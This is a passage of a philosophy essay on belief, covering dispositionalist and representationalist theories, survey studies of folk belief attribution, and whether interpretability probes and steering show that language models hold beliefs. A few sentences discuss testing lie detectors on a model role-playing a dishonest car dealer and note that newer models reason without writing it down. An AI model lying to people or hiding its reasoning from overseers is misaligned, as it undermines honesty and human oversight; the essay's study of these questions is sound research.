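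The second problem is to say which representation sends Cynthia to the kitchen when she wants a drink. It could be the representation that there is beer in the fridge, or the one that there are at least three bottles in the door. A representationalist could answer that she has one detailed mental map, and that each of these sentences describes part of it. Schwitzgebel replies that nobody could use the whole map at once, so we would still have to ask which part she used. But researchers may be able to answer that, at least roughly, by changing one part of what she knows and seeing whether she goes somewhere else.

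The third problem is gradual belief. In *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, a set of lecture slides on the chapter, Ludwig describes a spectrum from wholehearted white supremacism to wholehearted egalitarianism, with no point at which the racist belief suddenly disappears. Representationalists have several ways to allow for degrees. Carruthers, in *Belief and Knowledge*, suggests that people have ordinary beliefs about how likely things are, so the degree is part of what they believe. Rowbottom (2021), in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief*, appeals to people's dispositions to form representations. Carruthers's suggestion works well for someone who is 70 percent sure of something, but Juliet isn't unsure when she argues for equality. The best answer for her is probably still that she has two representations, each of which is easier to access at some times than at others. Moore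 and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that dispositionalists have no real advantage with in-between cases.

### What would change their minds?

In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, Schwitzgebel says he will abandon dispositionalism the day researchers find the structure people have when they believe, for example, that their daughter is at school. But he also says in the post that someone who acted and felt like a believer in a wide range of circumstances should count as one even without the usual structure, much as he later said of the alien tax attorney Rudolfo. It is hard to see how he could hold both claims. If researchers found the structure, he could treat it like the extraversion switch and say that it produces belief but doesn't define it.

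Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum should change their minds if someone explains the experiments equally well without structured representations. Research on memory might also be a problem for their view. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, uses this research to argue that if believing something requires a representation of it, there are no stored beliefs.

Mixed behavior alone is unlikely to persuade fragmentation theorists that they are wrong, because their theory is compatible with any arrangement of memory. If Juliet's reactions varied with her mood, her company and how rushed she was, they could give her another fragment for each variation. With enough fragments, the theory would be little more than a list of her dispositions, so they need to say in advance how many fragments she has and what gives her access to each. If she has just two, then whatever activates the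 egalitarian fragment should improve her grading, her hiring and her small talk together. If each of these changes independently of the others, the two-fragment account is probably wrong.

Suppose it passes this test, and researchers find both representations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that Juliet believes both things, while Schwitzgebel would say that she has contradictory representations and is in between believing and not believing. They could still agree about everything she will do and why. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that their dispute with dispositionalists is verbal, because they think representations explain the central features of belief. But if we ban the word "belief", as Chalmers suggests, they are claiming that representations explain how Juliet reasons, acts and changes her mind, and Schwitzgebel could accept that.

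Research could settle more in the case of the forgotten name. If the representation is gone and nothing else plays its role, both sides should say the belief is gone too. They would disagree if a trace survived but Schwitzgebel could hardly ever retrieve it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view implies that he would still believe the man's name was Guericke, even while sincerely saying he had no idea. According to Ludwig, Schwitzgebel finds this implausible.

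## Do ordinary people treat belief as a hidden state or as a pattern of behavior?

Analytic functionalists take the role of belief from everyday assumptions, so what people actually assume matters to them. On their view, the woman who calls her husband an impostor but goes on living with him believes what she says if most people let sincere speech outweigh conduct, but not if most people give conduct more weight. Philosophers usually rely on their own judgment of such cases, but some have asked other people.

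### When words and deeds conflict

For *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (2017), Rose, Machery and colleagues gave 5,788 people in 22 countries a story about a man named Don. Don suffers a brain injury in a car crash and recovers well, but he tells his friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version, he refuses to eat with her, go to the movies with her or share her bed. In the other, he continues to do all three. Each participant read one version and then said whether or not Don believes Katherine is an impostor.

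The researchers excluded 234 people who had misunderstood the story. Of the rest, 91 percent said Don believed it when his conduct matched his words, and 80 percent said so when it didn't. The second figure was significantly above half in 24 of the 26 samples. The exceptions were Iran, where people were divided, and Guangzhou in China, where a slim majority said he believed it.

Rose and colleagues conclude that people rank sincere assertion strictly above conduct as evidence of belief. If they are right, conduct counts only when a person has made no sincere assertion on the subject, so no number of friendly breakfasts with Katherine could outweigh what Don says. Loar, who gave action more weight than assertion, would then have the everyday role of belief backwards.

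The results support a weaker claim. If everyone followed this rule, the two versions of the story should have produced the same answers, but the answers differed by 11 percentage points overall, 27 in Mongolia and 34 in Guangzhou. The researchers accept that a minority of people may not follow it. Participants may also have imagined excuses for Don, like those Noordhof offers for real patients. Someone who assumed that Don had nowhere else to go could take his conduct fully into account and still say that he believes Katherine is an impostor.

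A yes-or-no question also leaves no room for in-between answers. A participant who thinks that Don half believes it has to round up or down, and if most such people round up, a figure of 80 percent could include many of them. An earlier experiment in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (Rose, Buckwalter and Turri, 2014) has the same problem. The researchers asked 121 people in the US about much the same story, and at least 90 percent of each group said yes, whatever Don did. But they asked some participants whether Don thinks Katherine is an impostor "at least on some level", which makes rounding up even easier. With only about 30 people per group, they could also easily have missed a difference of 11 points.

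In their second experiment, Rose and colleagues asked 202 people how far they agreed with a statement about Don. Some were given the statement that he believes Katherine is an impostor, and others that he believes she is his wife. The researchers also varied whether he had called her an impostor once or said it every day. From five experiments, they conclude that frequent assertion is a stronger sign of belief than even a long and consistent record of conduct, and that people see patients like Don as holding contradictory beliefs.

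This second conclusion is a problem for the dictionary rule. If people infer from Don's conduct that he also believes Katherine is his wife, they aren't disregarding his conduct, and the 2017 survey didn't ask about this second belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reach a similar verdict on Juliet, the professor who believes in equality but doesn't act like it. Ratings let people express partial agreement, but a middling rating is hard to interpret. It could mean that the participant thinks Don half believes the claim, or that they need to know more about him. Only the first would be semantic resistance.

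### Does "believe" have more than one sense?

People may have more than one role in mind when they talk about belief. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, tested this in three experiments with more than 1,800 adults in the US. They distinguish epistemic beliefs, which serve to represent the world accurately, from non-epistemic ones, which may serve to show loyalty, protect an identity or manage feelings.

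In the first experiment, 383 people each read one of eight short stories. In one, Adam hears a rumor that his old friend John stole money from a charity. The rumor doesn't fit what he knows about John, so he doesn't accept it, though strong evidence would convince him. In the matching story, he rejects the rumor out of loyalty and would have trouble accepting John's guilt even with strong evidence. Participants then chose between paired descriptions of Adam's attitude. The table shows how much the odds of choosing the first description rose when loyalty or a similar motive lay behind the belief, calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients.

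| Choice of description | Increase in the odds of the first |
|---|---|
| He "believes" it, or he "thinks" it | 2.4 times |
| He decided to believe it, or he decided whether to believe it | 2.7 times |
| He simply believes it, or he gives it some probability | 1.7 times |

Adam takes John to be innocent in both stories, and the differences remained when the researchers allowed for how certain Adam seemed. So people were apparently responding to how he holds the belief.

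The other experiments reversed the inference. Alex tells a survey company "I believe that there is alien life on earth", while Blaine says "I think that" there is. The 721 participants in the second experiment judged that Blaine would be more likely to change position in response to contrary evidence. In the third, 740 people guessed which of the two had later taken a particular action. They were more inclined to pick Blaine as the person who had anonymously donated $1,000 to research on alien threats than as the person who had become a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts. On average, though, they leaned toward Alex for both actions, probably because Alex sounded more certain.

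These results show that people can draw the distinction, but not that they usually do. In the second experiment, Vesga and colleagues told participants that one of the two speakers would change position and the other would resist, so participants only had to match the speakers to the descriptions. The researchers also accept that the two kinds of belief may be the ends of a continuum. Their experiments were not designed to rule out the simpler explanation that people recognize only one kind of belief but think loyalty or emotion can distort it.

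Suppose, however, that "believe" does have two senses. In one, Adam believes that John is innocent only if good evidence could change his mind. In the other, he believes it if he is committed to John's innocence and stands by it. Two neighbors could then know everything about Adam, including the state of every cell in his brain, and still disagree about whether he believes John is innocent. Asking the neighbors which sense they had in mind would help, but more facts about Adam wouldn't. This is a different kind of semantic resistance from the case of the man with thinning hair, because "bald" has a single sense with a blurred boundary. A hard case of belief could have both problems, since each sense of "believe" might also have a blurred boundary.

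Westra (2023), in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, draws a related contrast between Sally and George, a conspiracy theorist. If we expect Sally to look for her marble in the basket and she looks in the box, we conclude that we were wrong about what she believed. George protects his belief from counterevidence. He might say that what looks like Air Force One is a fake meant to fool the public.

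Delusions fit neither of the two kinds well. Fred's delusion about Wilma mostly resists evidence, like the loyal Adam's belief, but he can't adopt or drop it at will, and it isn't a way of being loyal to anyone. So the two senses may explain hesitation about religious and political convictions better than hesitation about Capgras patients.

Critics might say that a non-epistemic belief only resembles a belief. Vesga and colleagues reply that if these critics accept that the attitude exists and works differently from ordinary belief, the remaining disagreement is only about terminology. Chalmers's test would give the same result, because the two sides could describe Adam fully without the word "belief".

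### Are beliefs like colors?

None of these experiments shows whether people think of a belief as something inside the believer. The philosopher Devin Curry (not Gregory Currie, who thinks delusions are imaginings) argues that people don't think of beliefs as inner causes. According to Komorowska-Mach's *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, Curry holds that we mention people's beliefs to show what they were aiming at and what they are like, not to identify a mechanism that moved them.

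Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, develops this view by comparing beliefs to colors. Every surface reflects a certain percentage of the light at each wavelength. Two surfaces that reflect light differently can still look the same color to one person, and one surface can look different colors to different people. In the 2010s a photograph of a striped dress spread across the internet, and about 60 percent of people saw it as white and gold while about 30 percent saw it as blue and black. Curry concludes that an object doesn't have a color by itself. Being colored is more like being nutritious. Wood is nutritious for termites but not for humans, though its chemistry is the same in both cases.

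He thinks beliefs and inner states can fail to match in the same two ways. Suppose Delia orders a coffee, Mo the barista pours it, and Delia warns her three-year-old son, Roger, that it is hot. All three believe that the mug contains hot coffee. But Mo represents the coffee as a French roast from Guatemalan beans at 196°F, and is proud of getting the temperature right. Roger uses "mug" for anything people drink from, and is likely to conclude that every cup and glass in the café is full of scary hot coffee. So they share a belief despite having different inner states and dispositions.

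For the reverse case, Curry adapts an example from Daniel Dennett. Ella feels no joy, says she wants to die, and often has the thought that she could kill herself. Brown generally takes people at their word, so he says Ella believes she ought to kill herself. Jones is convinced that evolution has made this belief impossible, so he says she is confused about what she believes. Both men know all of Ella's dispositions and predict her behavior equally well. Curry concludes that she has the belief for Brown and lacks it for Jones, and that no further fact about her makes either man wrong.

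On this account, people believe something if they have a pattern of dispositions that an observer would recognize as taking it to be true. Curry allows that cognitive scientists may also discover inner states that deserve the name "belief", just as physicists might reasonably call a surface's reflectance its color. He denies only that these inner states are the beliefs people ascribe to one another.

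The coffee example is awkward for Lewis, who needs one state to play the role in people generally. He could answer as he did about the two calculators, by picking out a state broad enough for Mo, Delia and Roger to share. The example is easier for role functionalists, who don't need the three to share an inner state.

Ella's case is less convincing. Brown and Jones disagree despite being fully informed, as several of the forecasts allow, but Jones may be misusing the word because he holds a bad theory about evolution. If Rose and colleagues are right that people give sincere assertion the most weight, most people would side with Brown.

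### Is there anything behind the word?

In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko argues that people treat beliefs as inner causes but are mistaken to do so. In 2026 the journal *Semiotic Studies* published commentaries on the book and his reply.

Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, says that the everyday concept of belief has two parts. People decide whether to ascribe a belief by superficial criteria, such as what someone says and does. They then tend to infer that the person has a deep inner state that causes her behavior. If so, people treat belief as a pattern of behavior when deciding whether to ascribe it, and as a hidden state afterward.

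Posłajko's main evidence is the word "because". "She quit smoking because she believed it was hurting her health" seems to give a cause, just as "The fire started because the wiring was overloaded" does. Bantegnie replies in *Dispositionalism and Realism* that "because" isn't always causal. The number 7 is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it, but nobody thinks its divisors cause it to be prime. Posłajko answers that arithmetic is a poor model for actions because the link between reasons and actions is partly contingent. The smoker could have had the same belief and kept smoking.

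Komorowska-Mach agrees that people think minds contain real causes, but denies that this commits people to separate inner items called beliefs. When we say that branches are breaking because it is windy, we don't suppose there is an object called windiness. "Windy" stands for whatever is moving the branches. "Belief" could be a similar placeholder, which would explain why nobody tries to count a person's beliefs about a particular thing.

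This proposal seems quite close to realizer functionalism. "Whatever is moving the branches" describes a realizer by its role and doesn't imply that the realizer is small or self-contained. Lewis's definition also allows a realizer that includes much of the brain.

Kalis (2026), in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, questions whether everyday talk in Western countries carries any particular metaphysical assumptions about mental states. She also cites anthropological work on communities where people understand one another but rarely ascribe inner states. Posłajko concedes that treating beliefs as inner causes may be peculiar to Western culture.

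Posłajko also holds that belief is not a natural kind, and he explains this by comparing valves with predators. Both are defined by what they do, but valves have little else in common, whereas predators seem to share many further features that biologists can discover. He thinks beliefs are more like valves. Someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to swim, or may plunge in because she likes cold water, so we can predict little about what she will do from the belief alone. He calls his position minimal non-realism. On this view, beliefs exist, and it is often true to say that someone has one, but the category doesn't mark a real division in nature.

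Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, finds this hard to reconcile with our success in using the category. Detectives, for instance, can trick suspects into giving themselves away by keeping track of what the suspects believe. Zawidzki suggests that natural selection or shared social rules could make the features of belief occur together even if no single brain mechanism does. Posłajko replies that people may predict each other well through unspoken skill, and that talk of beliefs may contribute little. He grants that future research could prove him wrong.

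If Posłajko is right, "belief" doesn't work like "water", because researchers will find no shared structure behind the clear cases. This isn't an immediate problem for Lewis, since every valve still has some part that does the job. But preferring natural brain states, which seemed the best answer to Elliott's swapping argument, helps only if reasonably natural states fit the roles of particular beliefs. Posłajko's doubts extend to particular beliefs too.

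### What can a survey show about a word?

Bantegnie objects that people's opinions are irrelevant to whether belief is a natural kind. This seems right, but surveys can still provide evidence about which role the word "belief" names. If people know everyday psychology the way they know grammar, as Lewis thought, researchers can learn about its rules from people's judgments about examples, much as linguists do. The answers about Don are then good evidence that assertion is a large part of belief's everyday role.

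They are weaker evidence about what the word refers to. If "belief" works like "water", a large majority of uninformed people could be wrong about Don, just as Putnam's visitors to Twin Earth were wrong at first about XYZ. People's judgments after learning how Don's mind works would be stronger evidence.

If, for example, 80 percent of people say yes and 20 percent say no, they may be using the word in two senses, or they may share one sense, all find the case close, and mostly lean the same way. To find out which, researchers would need to ask each person how sure they are and what would change their mind. If Komorowska-Mach is right, many people have no opinion about whether beliefs are discrete inner things until someone asks, so a survey on that question might partly create the opinions it records.

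Surveys that ask people who believes what can't decide between realizer and role functionalism, since the two views can agree on every case. Even the choice between looking at Don alone and looking at people generally remains open, because Lewis can say that Don is in the state that plays the role of belief in most people, while a functionalist who looks only at Don can say that sincere assertion fills enough of the role. A survey about Schwitzgebel's Daiyu, who neither says nor does anything that fits her supposed belief about pearls, would better separate these two explanations.

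The experiments on Don varied his behavior, and those on Adam, Alex and Blaine varied motives and wording. A more direct test of the forecasts would keep behavior the same and vary the inner workings. Researchers could describe a visitor like Rudolfo, the alien tax attorney, and ask whether he believes that taxes are due in April. They could then tell some participants that he reasons and plans with unfamiliar machinery, and others that he looks up every response in a huge list. All participants could then revise their answers, with "partly" as an option. The table shows what we should expect on three simple views of the everyday concept.

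| If people treat belief as | After learning about the machinery | After learning about the look-up table |
|---|---|---|
| A kind with a hidden structure, like water | They stop ascribing the belief | They stop ascribing the belief |
| A state that plays a role, or having one | They still ascribe it | They stop ascribing it |
| A pattern of outward behavior | They still ascribe it | They still ascribe it |

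The researchers should also ask participants whether the visitor has feelings. Someone might stop ascribing the belief only because she thinks a look-up table can't feel convinced of anything. She would be agreeing with Smithies, but without this question she would seem to agree with the functionalists.

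## Can looking inside a language model show that it has beliefs?

Researchers can examine the inside of a language model in ways that nobody can examine Fred or Juliet. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simulated neurons, that engineers have trained to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. They often answer questions about taxes and bridges correctly, so it is natural to say that they believe their answers. Researchers can stop a model at any step, change one number inside it, and run it again to see what difference the change makes, which no neurologist can do with a patient.

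### Exact numbers, partial understanding

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model continues the words "New Orleans is in". The model turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier words to later ones, so the vector for "Orleans" includes some information from "New". A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last word's vector to assign a probability to every possible next word, and "Louisiana" should get a much higher probability than "banana". The model adds a likely word to the text and repeats the process.

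Numbers called weights control all of these steps. During training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. Later, engineers adjust them again to favor the kinds of answers that people rate highly. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the vectors, or activity, are different for every prompt.

Anyone who has the weights can read all these numbers exactly, but the model is still far from fully known in the sense that matters to functionalists, because a list of numbers doesn't show which patterns of activity cause which others. A team at the AI company Anthropic spent years trying to break models into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team has shifted from that goal toward research likely to help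 with safety within about 18 months, partly because it increasingly needs to explain unwanted behavior in current models. A team at Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Some researchers are more hopeful. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 percent of the units he audited in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important finding but doesn't think it means anyone will soon solve interpretability. Someone who knew the main job of every neuron would still have to work out what millions of them do together.

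### How a probe works

Researchers looking for one particular piece of information can skip most of that work and use a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with a network of three neurons. Suppose their average activity on text about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from (0, 0, 0) to that point gives a direction, and activity far along it suggests that the text is about cats. There might also be a direction for truth.

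A linear probe for truth calculates

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the model's activity at some layer, w is a list of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the statement is true.

Real activity vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1.

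| Statement | Activity h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | 4.5 − 1 − 1 = 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Paris is in Italy | (1, 2) | 1.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5 | 0.18 |

The probe learns its weights from examples. It can start with every weight at zero, so that p is 0.5 for any statement. After each example, a program adds η(y − p)h to w and η(y − p) to b, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and η is a small step size. This turns w toward the activity a statement produced if the statement was true and scored too low, and away from it if the statement was false and scored too high. The researchers then test the probe on statements outside the training set. The probe never receives the sentences themselves during training or testing.

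Even this much training may be unnecessary. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares trained probes with a simpler method, which averages the activity for correct examples, averages it for incorrect ones, and checks which average a new example is closer to. The simpler method did as well as the trained probes. It scored 0.90, which means that, given one correct and one incorrect example, it would tell which was which about 90 percent of the time. The same structure appeared in nine models from five families.

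So the model's activity contains information about truth that isn't hard to extract. But that isn't enough to show belief. A tree's rings contain information about its age, and nobody thinks the tree believes that it is 80 years old. A truth direction could be like group C in the toy theory's dog, which was active whenever a full bowl was in view but didn't make the dog drink.

### Four conditions

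Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask for more than a successful probe. They first explain why one would look inside a model instead of relying on its behavior. We can learn which of two things a person thinks is more likely by letting her choose which to bet a dollar on, but a model can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. They also thought in 2024 that models did too little for anyone to infer beliefs from their behavior. That second reason is weaker now, because there are models that search the web, write code and send email, which Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*.

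Herrmann and Levinstein reject the skeptical argument that a model can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. They say it confuses what training rewards with how the system succeeds. Evolution rewarded humans for reproducing, yet humans came to track the truth about some things. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text. Block's look-up machine would produce sensible text without tracking the truth, so we have to investigate whether a model tracks the truth or is more like that machine.

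They propose four conditions for a belief-like representation, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** The representation should usually be right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Researchers can test this only on questions with settled answers, so they can't use claims like "humans have free will".

A probe's scores should be coherent across related statements. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". If a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Paris is not in France", its scores are incoherent, because the two should add up to about 1. This test doesn't require knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should still add up to about 1.

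**Uniformity.** The same representation, read in the same way, should work for cities, numbers, plants and everything else.

**Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it works out what to write. Suppose someone about to walk through rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as true should recommend the umbrella. If researchers alter that representation to mark the claim as false and the model then recommends the newspaper, the model was probably using the representation.

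Three of these conditions describe parts of belief's functional role, and the fourth concerns what plays it.

| Condition | Role or realizer? | Connection with the functionalists' account |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Role | Facts typically bring about matching beliefs, as in perception |
| Coherence | Role | Beliefs typically lead to what plainly follows from them |
| Use | Role | Beliefs typically guide what the believer does |
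| Uniformity | Realizer | One inner pattern does this work for every subject |

Accuracy fits the role less neatly than the table suggests. A model trained only on forged encyclopedias would have very inaccurate beliefs, even if they were reasonable given its training data. Lewis thought we should attribute to people the errors we would have made on their evidence, so his standard was closer to reasonableness than to truth. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that reasonableness may be the better standard in philosophy, but they choose accuracy because it is much easier to test and helps explain why models succeed.

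They also acknowledge that uniformity is a pragmatic requirement. If one pattern marks truth in every subject, researchers can train a probe on geography and use it to find out what the model thinks about job applicants. If a model tracked truth in a different way for each subject, it would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers wouldn't know where to look for them. Uniformity makes the representation more convenient for us, but neither kind of functionalist has any reason to make it part of what believing is.

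### Why the early probes failed

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes were impressively accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that none of the statements contained a "not". When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and the training method. Random guessing would be right about half the time. Accuracy fell this far even when they also trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

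Later work suggests a possible explanation. Friedman and Duede report that Bürger and colleagues found two directions related to truth. One separates true statements from false ones in general, while the other depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. In a simplified version, the activity has one number for each direction, and the second changes sign when the statement contains a "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements might end up with w = (1, 1) and b = 0.

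| Kind of statement | Activity h | w·h | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| True, negated | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| False, negated | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |

The probe is right about every affirmative statement but useless for other statements. The two numbers always agreed in its training data, so training could not teach it to ignore the second. With enough examples of both kinds of statement, it would learn to use only the first number.

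Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels by looking for a pattern that classifies a statement and its negation consistently. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also fragile because, they argue, truth isn't the only property that meets this condition. For example, being believed by most Westerners may follow nearly the same pattern, so a probe could find that property instead. High accuracy doesn't rule out such alternatives either, because "true" and "true and easy to verify online" will pick out much the same statements on any list of settled facts.

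Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark got better results, which Friedman and Duede summarize as showing that large enough models have a clear linear structure for truth that carries over from one set of statements to another. But the direction for affirmative statements about cities seemed to differ from the direction for negated ones, and Herrmann and Levinstein took this as weak evidence against uniformity.

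A probe's failure on new material may be weaker evidence against a general truth direction than researchers thought. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a probe can fail because researchers missed the general direction, even though the model has one. This happened in the simplified example, where the first number was a perfect guide to truth from the start. A probe that works on every subject also doesn't rule out further directions that are specific to a single subject.

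Researchers can also look for the wrong concept. Some models trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello appear to keep track of the board. But Friedman and Duede note that probes for black and white pieces give very different results from probes that classify pieces by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. The same could happen with truth. If a model sorts claims by whether experts accept them, a probe for truth will find something nearly right, and nobody will notice the difference until the experts are wrong about a claim.

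### All four conditions in one study

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested for all four conditions together. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running vector for each word that every layer adds to. They also trained probes on the outputs of single attention heads (the "heads" in the title), which are units within a layer that each carry some information from word to word.

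Large models did well on accuracy, since their activity strongly separated true statements from false ones. They also did well on uniformity when the probes were trained on diverse data, because the same directions then worked across subjects. This fits the simplified example about negation, in which a probe needs varied examples to find the general direction.

The test of use involved steering, which means adding to or subtracting from the model's activity while it runs. In the first example above, "Paris is in France" produced the activity (3, 1). Subtracting w gives (1.5, 2), which lowers the probe's output from 0.92 to 0.32. This drop follows from arithmetic alone. The researchers want to know whether the model then behaves differently, and Mendozza and Søgaard found that it reliably does. *The Confidence Manifold* reports a similar result, in which steering along the learned direction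 changed error rates by 10.9 percentage points.

Coherence was the weakest of the four, and only moderate in all the models. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it partly by testing probes on sets of statements they hadn't been trained on, and partly with calibrated probes, whose scores can be used as probabilities because about 70 percent of the statements scored at 0.7, for example, are true. Moderate coherence doesn't count heavily against belief, because people's beliefs aren't very coherent either. Lewis's own beliefs about Nassau Street and the nearby railroad contradicted one another.

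The results for single heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Someone who thinks belief requires more than a modest functional role can accept all their results but still reject that conclusion.

What steering changes is also less clear than it seems. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false, altered its activity, and measured the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". Changing what the model takes to be true would shift those probabilities, but so would directly raising the probability of the word "False". *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis: We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts* (2026) connects probe scores with the answers a model may go on to give. If a probe mostly detects which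 answer is coming, steering along its direction changes the answer without first changing anything like a belief.

The umbrella question is a better test because the word "false" appears nowhere in the recommendation to take a newspaper. A change in that recommendation would therefore show that the altered representation had combined with a goal to produce a new plan. Herrmann and Levinstein give the umbrella only as an illustration, and they say that nobody yet has thorough tests of whether a model uses a representation across different tasks. Such tests are difficult because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so researchers can't predict what a belief will make a model do until they know what else is going on inside it.

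### Believing and playing along

Chalmers calls the wider project propositional interpretability. It aims to explain a model by its propositional attitudes, such as what it believes and wants, and probes are one of its main tools. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein, who take a similar approach, argue that models have real internal representations on several theories of representation, but they find the evidence unclear on whether those representations guide action as beliefs would. They still expect to learn more from studying a model's internals than from its behavior, since researchers have what they call "perfect internal access".

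Friedman and Duede think this gets the order wrong. Their best argument concerns acceptance, the attitude of a lawyer who treats her client as innocent for the length of a trial. Suppose a language model only accepts things and never believes them. What it accepts would affect what it writes, could concern any subject, and would have to fit together fairly well. A representation of what the model accepts could therefore pass much the same tests as a representation of what it believes. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. A belief should change with the evidence but not with the setting, while an acceptance should change with what is at stake. Researchers who train a probe on a list of facts about cities do not vary the stakes, so they are not testing for this difference.

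Fragmentation raises the same problem. If a model has separate stores of beliefs that different situations call up, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think people do, then a probe tested in one situation may miss most of them.

Recent work on stories shows how much context can matter. Suppose a story says that Anna believes a box is blue, although the box is really red. A model can answer questions about either color. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele and colleagues (2026) argue that the model stores both kinds of value in the same format and uses separate machinery to select the one needed for the answer. They located the stored value with questions about belief and swapped it into questions about reality, and did the same in reverse. The swaps moved the answer 87 to 95 percent of the way across three models, compared with a baseline of 3 percent.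 The selecting machinery hardly transferred. A companion paper finds the same arrangement for fiction and counterfactuals.

These experiments are about a character's beliefs, not the model's own, but they bear on which part of a model could be a belief. If the stored value for "blue" looks the same whether blue is the box's actual color, Anna's mistake or part of a fairy tale, then a probe on that value can't reveal whether the model takes the box to be blue. The stored value would then be a poor candidate for the core realizer of belief, which would have to include the mechanism that distinguishes these cases.

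Role-play makes lie detectors hard to test, too. Researchers need examples in which a model says something it believes is false. If they tell the model to play a crooked car dealer, it will promise that a wreck runs perfectly. This could be a lie or something more like an actor's line, and the model might even have stopped representing the car as a wreck while it plays the part. The researchers can't label the example without knowing what the model believes, which is what they hoped the detector would help them find out.

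Friedman and Duede recommend starting from behavior. They borrow an example from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubt that anyone could discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. People had to see birds flapping their wings before they could ask what feathers contribute. Krakauer and colleagues also describe electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They had to watch the fish hunt to learn that such signals mostly come from other fish and that prey produces narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

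A language model's natural habitat is conversation. To test a model there, Friedman and Duede suggest varying its training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) gives an idea of such a test. Freedman and Toni had models choose between pairs of invented profiles that differed in several graded attributes, and asked the models which attribute had mattered most. By varying the attributes, researchers can find out whether a model's choices follow a stable pattern or whether its stated reasons only imitate the reasons people give.

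The argument about acceptance seems right as far as existing probes go, but it doesn't follow that behavior is the better guide. Someone who studied only behavior could never distinguish a thinking machine from Block's enormous list. Behavior is also becoming harder to interpret, since Lindsey warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Researchers can also run a probe while they vary the circumstances. They could ask a model to draft a closing speech for the defense, probe it for whether it represents the client as guilty, and then ask it in a new conversation whether the client's sister should lend him money. A representation that changes with the assignment looks like acceptance, while one that stays the same until the model reads new evidence looks like belief. Friedman and Duede accept that probes can contribute, and object mainly to relying on them for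 most of the answer.

### Three conditions out of four

Schwitzgebel writes "belief*" for a belief-like state in a machine, so that people can discuss such states without first deciding whether the machine really believes anything. This resembles Chalmers's advice to replace a disputed word with several new ones. On Schwitzgebel's account of belief, a model might match much of the behavioral part of the stereotype for believing that Paris is in France, since its answers and trip plans will reflect this, and some of the cognitive part. But the stereotype also includes conscious experiences, and nobody knows whether a model has any.

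Realizer functionalists who leave feelings out of the role can examine the representation directly. If researchers find a direction in a model's activity that meets three of the four conditions, the realizer functionalist's conclusion should depend on which condition is missing.

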